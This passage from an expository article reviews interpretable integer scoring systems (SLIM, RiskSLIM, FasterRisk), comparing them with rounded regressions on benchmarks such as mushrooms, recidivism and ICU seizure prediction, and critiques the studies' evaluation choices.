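Ustun and Rudin also ran SLIM on eight datasets from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection that researchers use to compare methods. The datasets ranged from 250 to 32,561 examples and from 3 to 113 features. Ustun and Rudin tried six values of C0 on each dataset and gave the solver at most ten minutes per problem. With 12 problems running at once, each dataset took no more than an hour.

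| Dataset | SLIM error | SLIM features | Lasso error | Lasso features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous mushrooms | 0.0% | 7 | 0.0% | 21 |
| Breast cancer biopsies | 3.4% | 2 | 3.4% | 9 |
| Spam e-mail | 6.3% | 34 | 10.0% | 28 |
| Bankruptcy | 0.8% | 3 | 0.0% | 3 |

SLIM matched the lasso's accuracy on mushrooms with a third of the features and on breast cancer with two features instead of nine. On spam it made far fewer errors, but its model was longer and impractical to add up by hand. The lasso may also have done worse on spam than a well-tuned regression would. Ridge had an error of 26.3% there, far from the lasso's, although the two become the same model as their penalties approach zero. Such a large gap suggests that the penalties tried for at least one of them were not small enough. On bankruptcy, the lasso was slightly better, by two firms out of 250.

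The mushroom score fits on five lines because three of its seven features, the odors "none", "almond" and "anise", carry the same points:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Green spore print | 4 |
| Grooves on the stalk above the ring | 2 |
| Grows in clusters | 2 |
| Broad gills | −2 |
| No odor, or smells of almond or anise | −4 |

The paper's rule is to predict "poisonous" if the total is above 3, but this threshold must be a misprint, probably for −3. A foul-smelling mushroom with none of the other findings totals 0, so the printed rule would classify it as safe. But in the paper's C5.0 results, the 3,796 mushrooms with an odor other than almond or anise were poisonous. A threshold of −3 would classify these mushrooms correctly, since a mushroom with any of those odors scores at least −2.

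The solver proved every model optimal within the ten-minute limit for four datasets (mushrooms, breast cancer, bankruptcy and mammograms). Dataset size alone did not determine which problems were easy to solve. The mushroom dataset has 8,124 examples and 113 features, while a dataset on survival after breast cancer surgery, which is not among the four, has only 306 examples and three features.

SLIM beat the lasso at some model size on every dataset, but the lasso tended to do better at larger sizes, for example on the heart disease and mammogram data. Ustun and Rudin attribute this to SLIM's whole-number points. The lasso can give a minor feature a coefficient of 0.03 when the largest is 2, while SLIM must either leave the feature out or give it at least a tenth of the maximum points. This restriction matters more as a model includes more minor features. The solver had proved the mammogram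 models optimal, so an unfinished search can't explain that result. Overfitting might explain it, since the model with the fewest training errors doesn't always make the fewest errors on new cases.

The errors in the table are also somewhat optimistic, because Ustun and Rudin reported, for each method, the setting with the lowest average error on the test folds. They tried 1,000 settings for the lasso and six for SLIM, so this selection probably lowered the lasso's reported error more. Differences of a few tenths of a percentage point mean little in any case. On breast cancer, for example, SLIM's error had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across folds.

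### Predicting rearrest

Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, ran a larger test on data from 33,796 people released from prison in 15 American states in 1994. They used 48 yes-or-no features, mostly about age and criminal history, to predict six kinds of arrest within three years. They trained nine methods on two thirds of the people and tested them on the rest. Only SLIM was limited to eight features.

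To handle this many people, Zeng and colleagues grouped those with the same features and outcome, so that the solver needed only one error variable per group. They ran the solver for four hours per problem and kept 500 candidate scores. They then fixed the features of each candidate and searched again for its best points. This second search took seconds, because five yes-or-no features and two outcomes allow at most 64 kinds of record.

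| Arrest for | Share arrested | SLIM AUC | Lasso AUC | Best AUC of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any offense | 59.0% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Drug offense | 20.0% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| General violence | 19.1% | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Domestic violence | 3.5% | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Sexual violence | 3.0% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Fatal violence | 0.7% | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

On the first five outcomes, SLIM's AUC was within 0.02 of the best method's. SLIM did much worse on fatal violence, where its AUC fell from 0.73 in training to 0.62 in testing. Only about 240 people in the dataset were arrested for such a crime, so there were very few cases to learn from. Each AUC in the table summarizes 19 models trained with different weights on false positives and false negatives, so a user who adopts a single SLIM scoring system gets only one point on the ROC curve.

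For arrest on any charge, Zeng and colleagues printed a five-line score:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 2 |
| Five or more prior arrests | 2 |
| Prior arrest for a misdemeanor | 1 |
| No prior arrests | −1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

The SLIM model predicts an arrest if the total is above 1. On the test data it had a TPR of 76.6% and an FPR of 44.5%. A lasso model with five features had 70.9% and 43.8%, so SLIM found nearly 6 percentage points more of the people who were later arrested, with slightly more false alarms. A small CART tree had a higher TPR (79.1%) but also a higher FPR (47.9%), so it was not clearly better or worse than SLIM. All three models wrongly flagged more than 40% of the people who were not arrested. Zeng and colleagues suggest using scores like this one for screening, and note that sentencing requires a low FPR.

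## Comparison with rounding, and the reception of SLIM

Ustun and Rudin argue for SLIM largely on the grounds that rounding a regression makes it less accurate, but their experiments don't measure this loss. None of the eight methods they compared with SLIM produces a rounded score. Three produce trees or rules, and the other five keep real-valued weights. The results therefore don't show whether a hospital could round a regression in a few seconds and get a score as good as SLIM's.

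### A direct test of rounding

Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020), in *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, tested this. They built scores by a method they call "select, regress and round":

1. Choose up to k features one at a time, each time adding the one that most improves the fit.
2. Fit a lasso logistic regression to those features alone.
3. Rescale the coefficients so that the largest becomes M, then round them.

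They compared the rounding method with SLIM on 21 datasets from the UCI repository, limiting both to five features and to points from −3 to 3. SLIM had up to six hours per model, while the rounding method finished almost instantly. Both averaged 86% accuracy in ten-fold cross-validation. Always predicting the more common class would have averaged about 66%, so class imbalance alone doesn't explain the tie. SLIM's solver proved its model optimal on seven datasets, and the two methods were nearly identical there too, so an unfinished search can't explain the result.

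Jung and colleagues also measured the effect of rounding alone. With one to ten features, rounding to points between −3 and 3 changed the average AUC by less than one percentage point. This part of the study counts a category such as "credit history" as one feature even if it takes up several lines, so the "five-feature" score for German loan applicants has 13 lines with non-zero points. In the comparison with SLIM, each line counted as a feature.

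Their explanation is that a yes-or-no decision can tolerate a fair amount of error in the total behind it. A patient far above the threshold stays above it if the total shifts a little. To put a number on this, they treat the short score as the full regression's score plus random noise. If the full scores of positive and negative cases follow normal distributions with the same variance, then

AUC of the short score = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC of the full score) / √(1 + γ)),

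where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the full scores within each class. For a full AUC of 0.90 and γ = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28. Dividing by √1.5 gives 1.05, and Φ(1.05) is 0.85. The average γ that Jung and colleagues measured was only 0.22, which would lower an AUC of 0.90 to about 0.88.

The formula is an idealization because it treats rounding error as random. Patients with the same findings all get the same error, so an unlucky set of coefficients can misclassify a whole group. Still, results on the 21 datasets suggest that this doesn't happen often enough to matter on average. The comparison also imposed no limit on false positives and no sign constraints, the kind of requirements that ruled out most of SLIM's competitors in the apnea study.

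### From SLIM to RiskSLIM

In their later work on risk scores, Ustun and Rudin write that SLIM gives no probabilities, may rank patients poorly away from the threshold it was trained for, and may not scale to datasets with many patients. The first two limitations follow from the 0–1 loss. If two patients are both above the threshold, the loss is the same whichever has the higher total.

Their replacement, RiskSLIM, first appeared in 2017. It keeps the whole-number points and the penalty for each feature but uses the logistic loss:

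(1/N) Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ(λ · xᵢ))) + C0‖λ‖₀.

The total then converts into a probability through the usual logistic formula, and doctors can choose a threshold after seeing the risks.

This objective isn't linear, so RiskSLIM needs a different algorithm. The logistic loss is convex, so a tangent to its graph never rises above it. The algorithm starts with a rough linear approximation of the loss. When the solver finds a promising set of points, the algorithm computes the true loss there and adds the tangent as a new constraint, which makes the approximation more accurate nearby. Older methods solve a complete integer program before adding each tangent, which quickly becomes too slow. Ustun and Rudin add the tangents during a single branch-and-bound search. SLIM needs an error variable for every patient, but RiskSLIM uses the patient data only to evaluate the loss and its tangents, so that part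 of the work grows linearly with the number of patients.

The new loss also has disadvantages. C0 is no longer the training accuracy that a user will give up to remove a feature, so it is harder to choose in advance. Without error variables, users can no longer cap the false positive rate with a one-line constraint. Ustun and Rudin still recommend minimizing the 0–1 loss when users mainly need accurate decisions at one fixed threshold.

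### The RiskSLIM benchmark

Ustun and Rudin compared RiskSLIM with rounding on six datasets, allowing at most five features and points from −5 to 5. They left SLIM out because it gives no probabilities. Each rounding method started from penalized logistic regressions (lasso, ridge or elastic net). The traditional methods rounded the single best regression that met the size limit. The "pooled" methods rounded 1,100 regressions and kept the best result. In the version shown here, the pooled methods also polished each rounded score by changing its points one at a time whenever that lowered the logistic loss. Each cell gives the calibration error (lower is better), followed by the AUC.

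| Dataset | Nearest integer | Rescaled | Pooled and polished | RiskSLIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10.5%, 0.787 | 19.5%, 0.813 | 3.1%, 0.854 | 2.6%, 0.854 |
| Mammograms | 10.5%, 0.832 | 16.2%, 0.846 | 7.1%, 0.841 | 5.0%, 0.843 |
| Mushrooms | 22.1%, 0.890 | 8.0%, 0.951 | 4.6%, 0.986 | 1.8%, 0.989 |
| Rearrest | 7.3%, 0.555 | 24.2%, 0.692 | 1.4%, 0.676 | 2.4%, 0.699 |
| Spam | 15.0%, 0.620 | 29.5%, 0.875 | 16.3%, 0.913 | 11.7%, 0.928 |
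| Telemarketing | 2.6%, 0.574 | 11.2%, 0.700 | 1.3%, 0.760 | 1.3%, 0.760 |

RiskSLIM did best overall, but pooling and polishing came close. Traditional rounding did much worse, especially on calibration.

Nearest-integer rounding looks well calibrated on the telemarketing data only because it removed every feature from the final model. This left only an intercept of −2 (printed as 2 in the paper), which gives every customer an 11.9% probability of opening an account. The true share was 11.3%, so the calibration error on the training data was tiny even though the model did not distinguish between customers.

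### Why the two studies disagree

Rescaled rounding in this benchmark uses the same arithmetic as Jung and colleagues did, with 5 in place of 3. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies measured. On the rearrest data, rescaling had ten times RiskSLIM's calibration error, but its AUC was only 0.007 lower. Researchers who evaluated only yes-or-no decisions could easily have missed the calibration error.

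The calibration error is also partly avoidable. The benchmark multiplied the coefficients by a factor, then put the new totals into the original logistic formula without undoing the scaling. In the made-up regression with features A to D, this raised one patient's probability from 55% to 73%. Dividing the total by the same factor, 1.92, before applying the formula gives 63%. Instead of using the formula, Jung and colleagues looked up how often the outcome had occurred among training cases with each total. Their probabilities differed from those of a full lasso model by about 6 percentage points on average. Ustun and Rudin tried a similar repair called Platt scaling, which fits a new curve from totals to probabilities. It improved calibration but couldn't restore features that rounding had removed or correct the order of the totals.

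Rounding itself is probably not the main cause of the gaps in AUC, which reach 0.06 on the telemarketing data. On mammograms and rearrest, where the rescaled score had the full five features, its AUC was within 0.007 of RiskSLIM's. On the other four datasets it had only two to four features, and its AUC was 0.038 to 0.060 lower. A lasso penalty strong enough to leave very few features also shrinks their coefficients and may keep the wrong features. Jung and colleagues chose the features first, so they didn't need the lasso to select them.

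A study of seizure prediction supports this reading. Ustun and Rudin worked with doctors at the Massachusetts General Hospital to predict which intensive care patients would have a seizure in the next 24 hours, using 5,427 brain recordings from 41 hospitals. Before rounding, a penalized regression with at most four features had an AUC of 0.742, compared with about 0.845 for regressions with more than 25. After rescaling and rounding, the AUC was 0.761, no worse than before. RiskSLIM reached 0.801 with four features. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore came from shortening the regression rather than rounding it.

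RiskSLIM's AUC of 0.801 is more impressive because its score also satisfied a long list of requirements. For example, the score could use features describing specific brain-wave patterns or features describing any pattern, but not both. None of the traditional methods produced a score that met every requirement. The pooled methods did, but only with 2% to 20% of their settings, depending on the version, and their best AUC was 0.745 (0.754 in the paper's text). Estimating how well a pooled method would do on new patients required fitting 33,000 models, compared with six for RiskSLIM.

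RiskSLIM's solver also proved that its score was optimal on the training data, which helped the doctors decide which requirements to set. Someone who had tried only the pooled methods might have concluded that the requirements made an AUC of 0.80 impossible. With RiskSLIM, the team could compare the best four-feature score with the best five-feature one, which had an AUC of 0.816. They decided the improvement wasn't worth the extra time it would take to read a recording.

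### FasterRisk and better rounding

RiskSLIM can still be slow when there are many features. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, gave it 15 minutes per model. It finished on the mammogram data but ran out of time on models with more than four features on the income data, two on COMPAS (a rearrest dataset), and one on a loan dataset with 1,917 yes-or-no features. Many of those features were nearly the same, such as neighboring cutoffs of one measurement, which makes it hard for a solver to rule out alternatives.

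FasterRisk, which Rudin also worked on, returns to rounding but does it more carefully. It first builds a short regression by adding one feature at a time, keeping the ten best candidates at each stage. It then swaps individual features to create a pool of regressions that fit almost as well. Finally, it multiplies the coefficients of each regression by up to 20 different factors, rounds them, and keeps the version with the lowest logistic loss. It rounds the coefficients one at a time, at each step choosing the coefficient and the direction, up or down, that best offset the errors already made.

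Liu and colleagues use a lasso model to show why coefficients need to be multiplied by a factor before rounding. The model's largest coefficients are 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, which round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Doubling the coefficients first gives 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0, which preserves more of the differences. FasterRisk divides the total by the same factor when it computes the probability, so the rescaling doesn't ruin the calibration.

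The factor also removes a restriction in RiskSLIM, where one point always multiplies the odds of the outcome by e, or about 2.7, so a finding that multiplies the odds by 1.5 has to get either no points or too many. In one of FasterRisk's mammogram scores, a point multiplies the odds by about 1.36, so the score can represent weak and strong findings more accurately.

In the main tests on six datasets, Liu and colleagues found that FasterRisk had a higher AUC than RiskSLIM and the pooled methods, and finished within minutes without a commercial solver. Giving RiskSLIM an hour instead of 15 minutes didn't eliminate the difference. AutoScore, a method from 2020 that ranks features, divides measurements into ranges and assigns points, did so badly on some datasets that Liu and colleagues moved its results to an appendix to keep the graphs readable. These comparisons, like Jung's and the RiskSLIM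 benchmark, all come from the developers of one of the competing methods.

FasterRisk does not prove that its scores are optimal. It can bound how much loss rounding adds to a given regression, but not how far the final score is from the best possible one. Its optimization problem constrains only the number of features and the size of the points. Users with other requirements have to look through the pool for a score that meets them, whereas SLIM and RiskSLIM can include many such requirements in the search.

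### New objectives in 2026

*Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) names SLIM and RiskSLIM as its methodological predecessors and changes the objective again, this time to the usefulness of the decisions that follow from a score. Net benefit is usually defined as

(true positives − false positives × p/(1 − p)) / N,

where p is the risk at which a doctor would act. If a doctor would treat anyone with a risk of at least 20%, then p/(1 − p) is 0.25, so four false alarms cancel out one correctly treated patient. For a single p, SLIM can already maximize this quantity. Giving missed cases a weight of 0.8 and false alarms a weight of 0.2 produces the same ranking of scores, apart from SLIM's penalties. A new method is more useful when doctors disagree about p or want one score that works across a range of values.

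*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) uses language models to construct scores and discusses RiskSLIM, FasterRisk and AutoScore as earlier approaches. It says unequal points are appropriate when clinicians have more time or hospital software computes the score, because they can then improve calibration without adding much work. But if software adds the points, they don't need to be small whole numbers, which removes much of the original reason for SLIM. A short list of features would still be easier to check and cheaper to collect.

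### Simple scores and complex models

SLIM and its successors are also part of a wider argument by Rudin and her coauthors for making high-stakes decisions with models that people can understand. Ustun and Rudin point out that users of a short score can see how each finding affects the result and override it for good reason. Liu and colleagues add that linear models can be as accurate as the best machine learning methods if each measurement is split into enough yes-or-no features. But a doctor could not add up a model with dozens of cutoffs at the bedside.

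The evidence on the accuracy of short scores is mixed, so whether a more complex model is worth the need for a computer may depend on the setting. In tests by Jung and colleagues, random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, had an average AUC of 92%, compared with 87% for scores with five features. In a separate study of more than 100,000 bail decisions, a rule based only on a defendant's age and past failures to appear in court performed about as well as machine learning models with 64 features.

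People may still use simple scores badly. Jung and colleagues cite research in which human overrides made predictions less accurate, and other work suggesting that judges apply risk assessments inconsistently. In the apnea study, Ustun and Rudin present the doctors' verbal summary of the five-line score as a sign that the model was easy to understand, but the summary doesn't match the points for some women. Even people who had helped design the score could misread it. Anyone can find this mistake by adding up a few points, though, which isn't possible with a forest of a thousand trees.
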